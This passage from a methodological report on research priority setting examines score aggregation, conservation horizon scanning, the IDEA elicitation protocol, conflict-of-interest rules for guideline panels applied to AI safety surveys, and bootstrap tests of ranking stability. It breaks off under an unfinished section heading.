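An organiser who averages the scores assumes that a point gained on one criterion makes up for a point lost on any other. That is reasonable for separate benefits, such as less disease overall and a fairer distribution of health. It does not suit the first four CHNRI criteria, which form a chain: someone has to answer the question, the answer has to produce a treatment that works, and the treatment has to reach enough people to reduce disease. Rudan derives the criteria from the likelihood that research will pass from one stage to the next. This is a reason to multiply the scores, or at least to set a strict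 threshold for each criterion in the chain. The stakeholders' answers also suggest this. All three groups in the weights table gave answerability the lowest weight, yet the international network set its highest threshold, 54, for that criterion. People may see answerability as a condition research must meet, and not want to give extra credit for it beyond that.

Multiplying importance by tractability assumes that how much one rating matters depends on the other, and that zero on the scale means none of the quantity being rated. The first assumption fits the IAPS questions, since importance is the size of a benefit and tractability is the chance of getting it, so their product is the expected benefit. The second assumption fails because the ratings are degrees of agreement from 1 to 5, and "agree" (4) does not mean twice as much importance or tractability as "disagree" (2).

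This can change the order of areas with similar scores. Suppose O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the five answers from 0 to 4. Research on how LLMs reason, which ranks 12th, would score 4 × 2.5 = 10.00. Evaluation methodology, which ranks 14th, would score about 3.14 × 3.20 = 10.06 and overtake it. This renumbering would not change a ranking by averages.

Multiplying CHNRI scores would also cause problems. Each score is the share of scorers who were optimistic, not a probability, so the product has no clear meaning, and adding criteria would lower every product. Averaging the scores and setting high thresholds for the essential criteria is the safer fix, provided that organisers explain the thresholds better than they have so far.

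An AI safety exercise could justify multiplying by asking for numbers with real units, namely the probability that $10 million would solve a problem and the harm avoided if it did. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel were willing to put probabilities on levels of harm. But these questions take more effort than ticking a box, and few of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues invited answered even the easier kind of question.

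## Spotting emerging issues: horizon scanning in conservation

The IAPS survey and the CHNRI method cover only problems that someone has already thought of and listed. Horizon scanning is a structured search for issues that few people in a field know about but that could become important. In *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signs of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which monitors known issues. William Sutherland, a zoologist at the University of Cambridge, has led conservation scientists in an exploratory scan every year since 2009.

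Sutherland and Ockendon, in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, trace the idea of horizon scanning in conservation to biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce them, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental harms, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland thought they could have foreseen the issue if anyone had been looking for it.

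### From 96 issues to 15

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes every step of the seventeenth scan. The 26 panel members were scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Each submitted two to five issues that were new or largely unknown and might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. Members drew on their own research and consulted about 700 people by email, on social media and in conversation. People outside the panel suggested five of the 15 issues that the panel finally chose. One was the plastic fibre-optic cable that military drones leave behind in Ukraine, where it can kill birds and livestock.

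The members submitted 96 issues. The organisers excluded six about current shifts in government funding and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88. Each member then privately gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and potential impact. Because people tire when scoring a long list, the organisers sent out the issues in three different orders. They converted each member's scores into ranks from 1 to 88, so that someone who spread their scores widely had no more influence than someone who scored everything between 400 and 600.

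A single score for two criteria is quick to give but hard to interpret, because an issue may rank low either for being harmless or for being well known. The organisers partly made up for this by asking members which issues they already knew, and removed three high-ranking issues that more than 55 per cent of the panel had heard of. They also replaced one issue that raised ethical concerns and another that an earlier scan had covered. Members could argue for keeping issues that would otherwise drop out, and one was kept this way. In the end, 35 issues went forward for discussion.

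Before the workshop, in September 2025, each member looked closely at four or five issues that other people had submitted, so every issue had at least one reader with no stake in promoting it. At the workshop, members discussed the issues one at a time and scored each again right after discussing it. The organisers revealed the results only at the end, so members scored the later issues without knowing which earlier ones were ahead. The 15 issues with the best median ranks made the final list.

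Sutherland and Ockendon say that the organisers replaced means with medians to reduce bias. If one of 26 members moves a favourite issue from 30th place to first, its mean rank improves by more than one place, but its median rank barely changes. The procedure is a modified Delphi method in which members hold an open discussion between the two rounds instead of exchanging anonymous written comments.

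The final list for 2026 included weight-loss drugs, which could shrink the area used for farming if people eat less beef. It also included an unexpected rise in the saltiness of the Southern Ocean, and mirror-image versions of biological molecules, which could one day lead to organisms that immune systems cannot fight. The list does not rank the greatest threats to wildlife, and the panel left out the deep cuts to conservation funding in 2025 because they were already happening and widely known.

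The scan has a small budget. After the tenth one, Sutherland and Ockendon put the total at £9,000 a year and said they often spent less. The Natural Environment Research Council, a British public funder, had paid about £60,000 in all for ten journal papers and some related work. The budget probably doesn't cover panel members' time, in which case their employers bear most of the real cost.

### The record after ten years

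In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) used the scientific literature and news coverage to judge how far each of the 15 issues chosen in 2009 had developed. Five had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. In total, 11 of the 15 (73 per cent) had at least moderate effects, which Sutherland and Ockendon's blog post rounds up to "almost all".

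The people who made these judgements had an interest in the result. Eight of the review's nine authors were among the 23 who wrote *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010), which published the first list. They did report four weak or failed predictions, which counts in their favour. But "moderate" can be interpreted broadly, and six of the 11 successes depend on that rating.

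Reviews of past scans can be generous, as the 2026 paper shows. Sutherland and colleagues revisit six issues from the 2016 scan without explaining why they picked those six. One was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which they report "has undergone a rapid development". Their evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species and process recordings, which doesn't require superintelligence. A stricter judge might say that AI in general had developed as the panel expected, but that the paper offers no evidence about superintelligence, the issue the panel named.

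The summary of the 2019 review gives results only for the 15 issues the panel chose. Without a comparison with the issues the panel rejected, nobody can tell how much its judgement contributed. If half of all the issues submitted in 2009 went on to develop at least moderately, a random draw of 15 would include 11 or more that did about 6 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent developed, the chance would be about 22 per cent, and the panel's record would be unremarkable. People do not submit issues at random, so it is quite possible that many of the rejected issues developed too.

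The organisers could run this test with records they must already have. They would give independent judges the chosen and rejected issues in random order, without saying which were which, and ask how far each had developed. The fairest comparison would cover only issues that reached the workshop, setting those that made the list (15 in the 2026 scan) against those that did not (20). Including all the rejected issues would be unfair to the panel, because it rejects some for being well known, and those may already be growing.

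A review of chosen issues also does not measure how many important issues the scan missed. To count those, someone would have to list the developments that most affected conservation over a decade and check how many had appeared in a scan beforehand. The scan would have missed biofuels if it had existed in 2005.

Horizon scans need to be early as well as accurate, because a warning is only useful if it comes before everyone else notices the issue. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) says that the conservation scans identified microplastics, gene editing for invasive species and cultivated meat about six years before they attracted public attention. Sutherland co-wrote the paper, so its assessment is not independent, but outsiders can check publication dates more easily than judgements of effect.

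Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that the horizon scan is meant to improve preparedness, not accuracy. This is a reasonable defence, partly because a warning that leads people to prevent a problem can later look like a false alarm. For example, the 2016 panel worried about unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice melted, and in 2021 an international agreement banning it for at least 16 years took effect. However, Sutherland and colleagues say they cannot determine whether listing an issue affects what happens to it.

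The claim that horizon scanning improves preparedness also needs evidence. In the 2019 review of 12 conservation organisations, the share working on an issue had risen for nine of the 15 issues and fallen for six. That is a modest gain, and some of it would have happened anyway. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* attributes weak uptake to the gap between scans and organisations' established priorities. It proposes that organisations review the results together and that each state in advance what event would trigger it to act.

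### Whether discussion improves estimates

The conservation panel scores every shortlisted issue twice, with a discussion in between. Researchers can test whether a second round makes experts more accurate only by using questions whose true answers will become known. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports such a test on the Great Barrier Reef.

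IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first investigates a question alone and privately gives a best guess, a lower limit, an upper limit and their confidence that the truth lies between the limits. The organisers then show the experts the group's answers, labelled with code names. The experts discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question, without trying to agree, and each privately makes a second estimate. The organisers average the second estimates.

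Since people choose different levels of confidence, the organisers stretch or shrink everyone's limits to a common 80 per cent:

adjusted lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lower limit) × 80 ÷ stated confidence

The upper limit works the same way. If someone guesses 4, with limits of 2 and 10 and 50 per cent confidence, the adjusted limits are 0.8 and 13.6. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people are less overconfident when they state their own confidence than when they are asked for an 80 per cent range.

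The researchers asked 14 questions about events that monitoring agencies would measure within months, such as water temperatures, wind speeds and the number of coral-eating starfish on a particular reef. The agencies later changed how they counted stranded turtles, which left 13 usable questions. Of 305 people invited, 76 answered the first round. The researchers divided them at random into eight groups, which discussed the answers by email for ten days, and 58 completed the second round. The exercise took five weeks and needed only a conference call, emails and forms.

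To compare errors across different units, Hemming and colleagues rescaled the answers to each question so that the lowest guess was 0 and the highest was 1. They then calculated:

error = average of |log₁₀((truth + 1) ÷ (estimate + 1))|

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the worst possible score on a question is about 0.31. The table shows the median errors.

| Whose estimate | Before discussion | After discussion |
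|---|---|---|
| One participant | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Average of a group of 5 to 9 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Average of all 58 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Averaging a group's estimates before any discussion cut the error by about 0.01 compared with a single participant's estimate, at least twice the further reduction from discussing and estimating again. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people together.

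Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall, and about two-thirds of their changes moved them closer to the truth. The evidence that groups improved is weaker. Six of the eight became more accurate, but if each group had been equally likely to improve or worsen, six or more would have improved about 14 per cent of the time. When a group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth on only 52 per cent of questions. Groups improved more on their ranges. The typical group's 80 per cent ranges contained the truth on 69 per cent of questions before the discussion and 77 per cent afterwards.

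Part of the improvement came from correcting mistakes. The facilitator reworded two questions that turned out to be ambiguous between rounds. On the starfish question, where the true answer was 0.14 per survey tow, one participant had written 60 and corrected it to 0.6. Another was mistaken about the reef's location. A second round is a good way to catch such errors, but a careful pilot of the questions would catch some earlier.

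Hemming and colleagues had no control group that revised its estimates without seeing anyone else's, and they acknowledge that people might have improved simply because they had a second chance to think. In other studies they review, discussion sometimes produced conformity and overconfidence, but it tended to improve accuracy when organisers used it to clarify questions and look for contrary evidence instead of seeking agreement. There was little sign of conformity in the reef study, where participants changed a median of only three of their 13 best guesses.

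The study also casts doubt on the common practice of choosing raters by their claimed expertise. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, even on questions within a participant's own subject. O'Brien and colleagues and Saeri and colleagues both let experts judge only the topics they said they knew. That may still be sensible, because rating an AI research area takes more background knowledge than guessing a wind speed.

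These results carry over imperfectly to a horizon scan. Hemming and colleagues restricted the method to facts that someone could later check, and no one can check whether an issue deserved 700 points out of 1,000. Discussion might improve such scores, or it might only shift them toward the most persuasive speaker's view. Judging research is somewhat closer to scoring issues, and IDEA's developers write in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that the protocol has helped groups predict accurately which published findings other researchers could replicate.

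### A yearly scan for AI safety

O'Brien and colleagues say that new challenges appeared between their survey and its publication. For example, the discovery that training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other areas came too late for their list. A yearly scan would supply new candidates for the next survey, where specialists would rate them alongside the established areas.

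A scan could not replace the survey, because a scan favors unfamiliar issues while the survey favors widely recognized ones. Tests for biological and chemical dangers came second in the IAPS ranking, but a scanning panel would reject them because nearly every member would have heard of them. A funder who relied on the scan alone would fund obscure issues and neglect the field's largest known problems.

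Horizon scans in other fields have covered AI, though mainly for its effects on those fields. Three of the 15 conservation issues for 2026 build on AI: tiny models that run on cheap field sensors, chips that compute with light, and simulations of whole ecosystems or cities. Kemp and colleagues listed machine learning for protein design among the bioengineering issues they expected to matter most within five years, and warned that someone could use it to make more lethal agents.

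The bioengineering scan is the closest model for AI safety. Researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which both studied threats to humanity's survival, co-wrote it. Thirty-eight people from 13 countries followed the IDEA steps. They proposed 83 issues, scored them privately for likelihood, impact and novelty, discussed 41 and chose 20. They sorted the 20 by when they would matter, with five within five years, nine in five to ten years and six after ten years. They did not rank them, to avoid a false impression of precision.

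Kemp and colleagues' list differed substantially from one that a smaller British and American group made in 2017. They attributed this to a more varied panel, better methods, a broader definition of bioengineering and changes in research. Since all four changed together, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from changes in research. AI safety organisers could avoid this problem by keeping some panel members from year to year and having the panel rescore some of the previous year's issues.

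Conservation's horizon of five to ten years is too long for AI safety, where most of the research on a topic may be less than two years old. An AI panel might look six to 24 months ahead instead, and might need to scan more than once a year. A scan need not take long. The conservation panel met in September 2025 and published its list at the start of December.

Finding the right people would be harder in AI than in conservation, where Sutherland and Ockendon admit that they have struggled to recruit members who understand new technologies well. Staff at the companies that build AI models are often the first to see a new problem, but they may not be free to talk about it. Organisers could let them submit issues anonymously through a panel member they trust, although the rest of the panel would then have less evidence for judging those issues.

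Some issues would also be dangerous to publicise. A list of little-known ways to defeat AI safeguards might help people cause harm, unlike a report that the oceans are darkening. The conservation panel had to set aside one issue for ethical reasons, and an AI panel would probably face that choice every year. It could tell the affected developers first and publish only a general description. It would also need a rule about issues that members had written with AI. The 2026 conservation panel gave two such issues extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15.

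An AI safety panel could also produce evidence that the conservation scan still lacks, on whether the chosen issues develop more often than the rejected ones and whether discussion makes members' estimates more accurate. Alongside the usual scores, members could estimate the probability of checkable events, for example that at least two independent teams will reproduce a new kind of model failure within a year. The organisers would do the same for the rejected issues. They could assign half the panel to discuss the issues between rounds and the other half to revise alone, and would have results within two years.

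## Who may vote, and how conflicts of interest are handled

The people who know a subject best, such as AI company staff on a scanning panel, often stand to gain from decisions about it. A researcher who rates a topic as promising may later apply for funding to study it. Medicine has detailed rules on conflicts of interest for the expert panels that write clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on treatment. These panels judge treatments rather than research, but like priority-setting panels, they are small groups whose opinions can decide how other people spend money.

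A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or intellectual stake that could bias a panel member's judgement, whether or not it does. *Guidelines International Network*, a paper by a worldwide association of guideline developers, quotes a definition under which a conflict exists if an independent observer could reasonably ask whether someone is acting for personal gain.

### The rules for guideline panels

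*Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), from the US Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine), contains standards that other organisations have since adapted. Under these standards, before the organisers choose the panel, candidates should declare in writing every current or planned interest that bears on the topic. Members should then discuss the declarations, and each should explain how their conflict could affect particular recommendations. They should also sell any investments, their own or their family's, whose value the guideline could change, and leave the advisory boards of affected companies.

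The institute prefers panels with no conflicts. It accepts that some panels cannot work without conflicted members, such as surgeons who earn much of their income from the operation under review, but they must be a minority. The chair must have no conflict, and funders may take no part in developing the guideline. Experts who have both a conflict and unique knowledge can advise the panel as consultants and comment on its drafts, but should generally not be members.

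The Guidelines International Network published nine principles in 2015, when it had 100 member organisations. The American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* (2015) describes six of them. The principles are more flexible than the American standards about the chair, who may stay despite a conflict if a co-chair without one leads the panel. They are more explicit about the decision itself, because nobody with a direct financial conflict may help decide whether to recommend a treatment, or how strongly. Experts with conflicts may join the discussion of individual topics, provided the organisers hear a balance of opinion. An oversight committee writes and applies the rules, and the panel publishes its members' interests where users of the guideline can easily find them.

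The World Health Organization (WHO) handles conflicts of interest case by case. Outside experts fill in a declaration form, agree that WHO may publish what they declare, and cannot start work until WHO has assessed the form. If someone declares a possible conflict, the compliance department can advise one of three responses. If the conflict is trivial, WHO discloses it in the published guideline and takes no further action. If it affects only some topics, the expert stays away when the group considers those topics and does not see the documents about them. If it is serious, the expert cannot join the group.

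WHO is stricter with companies. It accepts no money from them for guidelines, directly or indirectly. Employees of an interested company may contribute only if the guideline would not be valid without their information or opinions, and then every interested company, or the industry's umbrella body, must have the same chance to contribute. Company employees may never attend a meeting that decides the final recommendations. They do not fill in the declaration form, because WHO treats them as representatives of their employers rather than as people giving personal advice.

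### Financial and intellectual conflicts

The Institute of Medicine counts these financial interests as conflicts: shares, patents, royalties, consulting fees, payment for testifying in court, company-sponsored research and income from treating patients. It also counts research grants from governments and foundations. Someone has an intellectual conflict if they wrote a paper, or hold a research grant, directly related to a recommendation under discussion, because they may have become attached to a point of view.

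Organisers can remove a financial conflict of interest more easily than an intellectual one. A member can sell shares, and a panel can usually find someone who never owned any. A researcher can't undo having written a paper, and if they are excluded, the panel may lose unpublished details about how the study was run. Organisers therefore tend to balance intellectual conflicts by including people who are known to disagree.

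Intellectual and financial conflicts of interest are hard to separate in priority setting. A researcher's favourite idea and next grant application usually concern the same topic, so voting for the idea also favours their own funding. The James Lind Alliance avoids the problem by barring researchers who do not treat patients from its final vote, whatever interests they have declared. Organisers can apply this rule without judging how serious anyone's conflict is. However, the voters may not know which questions researchers could realistically study, so someone has to work that out after the vote.

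### Whether conflicted panels decide differently

One of the more direct tests that the Institute of Medicine cites is a 2006 study by Lurie and colleagues of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. Committee members regularly declared valuable financial interests but rarely stood aside. At most meetings, excluding the members with conflicts made the vote less favourable to the drug, though this would not necessarily have changed the decision. For example, if two supporters in a 9 to 3 vote have conflicts, excluding them still leaves a 7 to 3 majority for the drug. Conflicts can change a ranking more easily, because a small shift in an average score can move an item several places.

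There is more evidence on professional background. Hutchings and Raine reviewed 22 studies of how a panel member's specialty affects judgement. Overall, people who performed a procedure considered it appropriate for more patients than people who did not. In five studies that compared single-discipline panels with mixed ones, the mixed panels were generally more cautious. These studies cannot show whether surgeons, for example, favour an operation because they earn money from it, because they have seen it work, or because people who believe in an operation are more likely to learn it. All three could bias a vote, but only the first is a financial conflict.

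People are also poor judges of their own bias. In a survey of guideline developers, 7 per cent thought their relationships with industry had affected their recommendations, while nearly 20 per cent thought industry had influenced their co-authors. Both figures could be correct only if the respondents happened to be less biased than their colleagues. Asking members to explain how their conflicts might influence them may therefore be of little use unless other panel members can challenge the answer.

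The institute reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so organisers cannot use them to correct a biased score. On company funding, the institute had only individual cases, the best known of which concerns a guideline on severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The drug company Eli Lilly was the main funder, and many panel members had ties to it. Critics said that the panel undervalued studies of standard treatments and did not address worries about the side effects of a Lilly drug. Lilly and the panel replied that the recommendations rested on high-quality randomised trials. Outsiders cannot tell whether the money influenced the recommendations, because no second panel looked at the same evidence, but the guideline lost much of its credibility because of the funding.

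### How well organisations keep the rules

Before the 2011 standards, guidelines often omitted the information readers needed to check for conflicts of interest. The Institute of Medicine cites a review in which 67 per cent of 431 guidelines by specialist medical societies gave no information about the professionals on the panel. Another review covered more than 200 guidelines, over half of which disclosed neither financial sponsors nor the authors' financial conflicts.

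Disclosure has since become more common than limits on who may decide. Of 36 organisations that issue guidelines, 33 met the institute's standard on disclosure, but 31 met no more than four of its seven standards on conflicts of interest. Sixteen limited members with conflicts to a minority, but 12 of these organisations exceeded the limit in at least one guideline. Fifteen barred people with conflicts from serving as chair, but 10 of these organisations had a chair with a conflict.

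*Reporting of declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines* examines 176 guidelines. About a third (56) left readers unable to tell whether outside contributors had conflicts or what WHO had done about them. Of these, 19 did not report any declarations, 25 reported declarations but not whether anyone had a conflict, and 12 (of the 57 that reported conflicts) did not report how WHO had managed them. The guidelines reported financial conflicts more often than other kinds. Experts on a medical topic have usually published on it, so the difference is probably because people notice and declare payments more readily.

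In *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines*, a large majority of respondents wanted to update the 2011 standards, with conflict-of-interest management among the main areas to revise.

### Conflicts in the AI safety exercises

A researcher who wrote a key paper on an AI safety topic has an intellectual conflict when rating that topic, by the Institute of Medicine's definition. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly such researchers for the IAPS survey. They asked respondents to rate only areas they knew, and hoped this would make any bias towards respondents' own work more uniform across areas. They could not check whether it did, because responses were anonymous. Invited experts may also have forwarded the survey to others, so nobody knows how many of the 53 respondents rated their own field.

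If raters overrated every area by the same amount, say half a point, the ranking would hardly change, but the scores would be too high. This weakens the finding that nearly every respondent saw at least one area as both important and tractable. Researchers usually choose a field because they think it matters and they can make progress in it, so a panel of specialists rating their own fields would probably produce this result even if most of the work were a poor use of money.

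Uneven bias would change the ranking, because so few people rated each area. For example, research on quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI capabilities came ninth, with an average of 4.25 on both questions from four raters. If one of the four had rated it a point too high on both, the unbiased averages would be 4.00, its promise score would fall from 18.06 to 16.00, and it would rank 15th at best.

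The tractability question also gives respondents a financial motive, since the extra $10 million it describes could go to them. Among the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. They may be right, but some of them may also be people who would receive that funding. O'Brien and colleagues propose that future surveys ask respondents for their areas of expertise and include the answers in the analysis, which organisers could do without asking for names.

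Saeri and colleagues declare that the five members of their core team have no competing interests. They add that some panel members may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI, but that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them in aggregate limits the influence of any individual's interests. These measures work well against a single biased member. Even for the risk with the fewest raters, 34, a member who raised a severity estimate by a full point would move the mean by only 0.03. The measures do not help against an interest that many members share, because it would bias the average itself. For instance, people who work on AI risk and governance may gain influence and funding if others see the risks as severe. Many panel members are named as authors, but readers cannot match names to ratings.

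The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. WHO's rules for guidelines would have barred the team from taking the money, and the Institute of Medicine's would have barred the bank from reviewing the design. The bank has a stake in the subject. The panel named finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, and it gave the most responsibility for reducing risks to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI, an allocation that suits a company that mainly uses AI. There is no sign that the bank's review affected either finding, and the risks on the list came from an existing database. The team could resolve the question by publishing the bank's comments on the design and what it changed in response.

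The 2026 Singapore text involved no vote, so recusal from voting was not possible. About one in ten of the contributors Casper and Mindermann list work for large AI developers, including Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance. If employment is the only conflict counted, that is well within the institute's rule that only a minority may have conflicts. One of the 14 steering committee members is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up.

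Besides companies, the list includes other organisations with an interest. Seven of the people named, including a steering committee member and a writing coordinator, are from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. That is more than from any AI company. The Singapore government, which organised the meeting, supplied a steering committee member and two of the seven writing coordinators through its Infocomm Media Development Authority. This mixture may well have kept any one interest from dominating. But people who write a text together can also protect their interests by softening or removing sentences, and readers of the final version cannot see those changes.

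WHO would not accept the Singapore arrangement, in which company staff take part in a personal capacity. WHO assumes that employees speak for their employer because they depend on it for their salary. An AI safety exercise that followed WHO would let companies submit evidence, give their rivals the same opportunity, and keep all of them out of the discussion of the final wording.

The RAND and Irregular workshop comes closest to breaking the institute's limit on voters with conflicts of interest, which would be six of the 14 people who rated importance. Seven of them came from industry, though some may have worked for companies with nothing to gain from the agenda.

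### When nearly every expert has a stake

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave an AI safety panel with few competent members. The Institute of Medicine concedes that the most knowledgeable people often have conflicts and may have no substitutes. This is truer of AI safety, where a handful of people may have written everything on a new topic. Excluding them might do less harm than specialists expect, since expertise did not predict accuracy in Hemming and colleagues' reef study, though rating AI research takes more background knowledge.

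Organisers can keep most of the knowledge of experts with conflicts of interest by letting them advise but not vote. When the American College of Chest Physicians wrote its guidelines on preventing blood clots, clinicians with conflicts helped, but methodologists without conflicts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, had the final responsibility for summarising the evidence and rating its quality. In an AI safety survey, the leading researchers in each area could write a short statement of what has been tried, what has failed and what $10 million would buy. People from neighbouring areas would then read the statements, question the authors and vote.

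Barring people from rating their own area would not be enough. Guideline recommendations are mostly separate, so a member who leaves the room for one of them has little reason to distort the others. In a ranking, every area competes with the rest, so researchers who may not rate their own area can still help it by rating its rivals too low. With four raters per area, a rating that is one point too low reduces a rival's average by 0.25. Organisers could use medians instead of averages, or look for members who consistently rate their area's closest competitors much lower than other members do.

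A cap on conflicted members is easier to apply, but it has to hold for each area, not only for the whole panel. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association let up to half of a committee have ties to industry, and kept those members out of the relevant votes. A survey in which people rate only what they know could meet the same cap overall and still have some areas rated only by people with conflicts. The invented marks below show this for two areas with six raters each.

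| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders' marks | 5, 5, 5, 4 (average 4.75) | 5, 4 (average 4.50) |
| Outsiders' marks | 4, 3 (average 3.50) | 5, 4, 4, 4 (average 4.25) |
| Average of all marks | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Insiders and outsiders weighted equally | 4.13 | 4.38 |
| Outsiders only | 3.50 | 4.25 |

Six of the 12 raters are insiders, so the panel as a whole meets a rule that at most half may be insiders. The two areas tie on a plain average, but area B leads once outsiders count for at least half of each area's score. Weighting the two groups equally keeps everyone's marks, but in area A it gives the two outsiders as much influence as the four insiders, so one careless outsider could decide the result. To avoid this, organisers would need at least about five outsiders per area, which is more raters than many areas in the IAPS survey had in total.

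An easier step is to publish the results by affiliation and by whether the rater works in the area. This excludes no one and adds only two questions to the form. It can expose individual marks when a group is small. Only one IAPS respondent gave government as their main affiliation, so a separate government average would have revealed that person's marks. The Delphi panel was large enough for such figures to be published for broad groups. A funder could use a gap between insiders and outsiders to see which high scores depend on the people who would receive the money, and where to seek another opinion before paying. The gap would not show which group was right, since insiders may understand the work better as well as having more to gain from it.

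## How much a ranking depends on the panel and the method

Even a panel with no conflicts of interest includes only some of the experts the organisers could have asked, and another equally qualified group might rank the same list differently. Rudan recalls that journal reviewers commonly raised this objection to CHNRI papers, and that Sachiyo Yoshida of WHO set out to test it. She was testing stability, which means how little a ranking changes when the panel's size, its members or the scoring method changes. A funder who follows an unstable ranking is relying partly on which experts happened to reply to an email.

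### How researchers measure stability

Repeating an exercise with new panels would cost too much, so researchers simulate it. They randomly draw a smaller panel from one large panel, recalculate the ranking from its members' scores and compare it with the original. They do this many times for each panel size. They draw people with replacement, a technique known as bootstrapping, so the same person can appear more than once in a draw. Without replacement, a draw of 90 people from a panel of 91 would almost perfectly match the full panel because it would leave out only one person.

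The simplest measure of agreement is overlap, the number of top-20 ideas that appear on both lists. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole list. With n ideas, it is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. On a long list, the correlation can stay high while the top changes completely. Suppose a second panel swapped the top 20 of 205 ideas with the next 20, keeping the order within each group. The two top 20s would have nothing in common, but the correlation would be 1 − 6 × 16,000 ÷ 8,614,920 = 0.99, because only 40 ideas would have moved, by 20 places each. A funder who can pay for 20 studies should look at the overlap between the two top 20s.

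### How many raters are enough

In 2016 Yoshida, Rudan and colleagues applied both measures to a CHNRI exercise on newborn health, in which 91 experts had scored 205 research ideas on five criteria. They drew 1,000 random panels of each size, from 15 to 90 people. With 15 people, the typical panel agreed with the full panel on 12 of the top 20 ideas, compared with about two expected by chance. Agreement rose to 14 ideas with 50 people, 15 with 55 and 16 with 90. The rank correlation reached 0.95 with 45 people. The researchers concluded that 45 to 55 experts give a reproducible result, though they say their standard of 15 matches out of 20 was arbitrary.

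The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so going from 15 raters to 60 halves it, while going from 45 to 90 removes only 29 per cent. The error curve flattens gradually, with no threshold at 45 or 55 raters.

The comparison also makes the smaller panels look more reliable than they are, because each was drawn from the panel that supplied the "correct" answer. An organiser wants to know how well two separate panels would agree, and both of those would contain random error. By the square-root rule, two separate panels of 50 should differ about as much as a panel of 25 differs from the larger panel it was drawn from. That suggests they would share 12 to 14 of their top 20 ideas, so six to eight would change if someone repeated the exercise with new people. This estimate comes from one data set with an unusually long list, and panels would probably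 agree better on shorter lists.

Advice on the size of Delphi panels has rested on weaker evidence. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* recommends 8 to 23 members, and *From Opinions to Outcomes* recommends 10 to 15 for a panel of similar people and up to 20 for a mixed one. The upper figure of 23 matches the panel size in a single bootstrap study, *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* by Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005). They took the first-round answers of 23 specialists in healthcare quality, generated artificial panels of 1,000 and 2,000 from them, and found that the averages hardly differed. But the average of 1,000 draws from 23 people's answers has to be close to the average of those 23 people, even if all of them are unusual, so the result doesn't show what other specialists would have thought. Yoshida, Rudan and colleagues avoided this flaw by drawing panels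 smaller than the one they started with.

Newer research recommends larger Delphi panels. According to *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, 60 to 80 participants who all rate every item reproduce at least 80 per cent of results, and 20 to 30 people from each group, such as patients or clinicians, give moderate reproducibility. Doubling the panel adds little. *The COMBAT Project*, a plan for a Delphi study on surgery for children's brain tumours, cites 83 per cent for panels of 80 to 160. Organisers have started to use these figures. The plan for an asthma study, *Establishing a core outcome set for use in trials*, aims to recruit about 180 people so that at least 80 remain at the end, assuming that 30 per cent drop out in each round.

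### Different people, different lists

Random draws show how a ranking changes when organisers replace panel members with similar people. Yoshida, Rudan and colleagues also split the 91 newborn health experts into different types. The 53 who worked in high-income countries and the 38 who worked in low- and middle-income countries shared only eight of their top 20 ideas. Researchers and non-researchers shared ten. Two random groups of those sizes would probably have shared 12 or 13, so chance doesn't seem to easily explain the difference between the country groups. Profession seems to have mattered somewhat less than where people worked.

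The four groups agreed much more about the top few ideas. One idea came first in all four, and two others made every group's top five.

Experts in poorer countries also scored more generously. Their median score for the ideas' effect on equity was 72 out of 100, against 48 from experts in richer countries, and their median for the potential to reduce disease was 54, against 32. Generous raters don't distort a ranking when everyone scores every idea, because they raise all the scores. In the IAPS survey, respondents chose which categories to rate, so a generous respondent raised only the areas in those categories. An area's average therefore partly reflects how generous its raters were.

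*Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* suggests that stakeholder groups are likely to disagree little on most items. This need not contradict the newborn health result, because two groups can give almost the same average score to every item and still produce different top 20s when many items have similar scores.

### The same people, a different question

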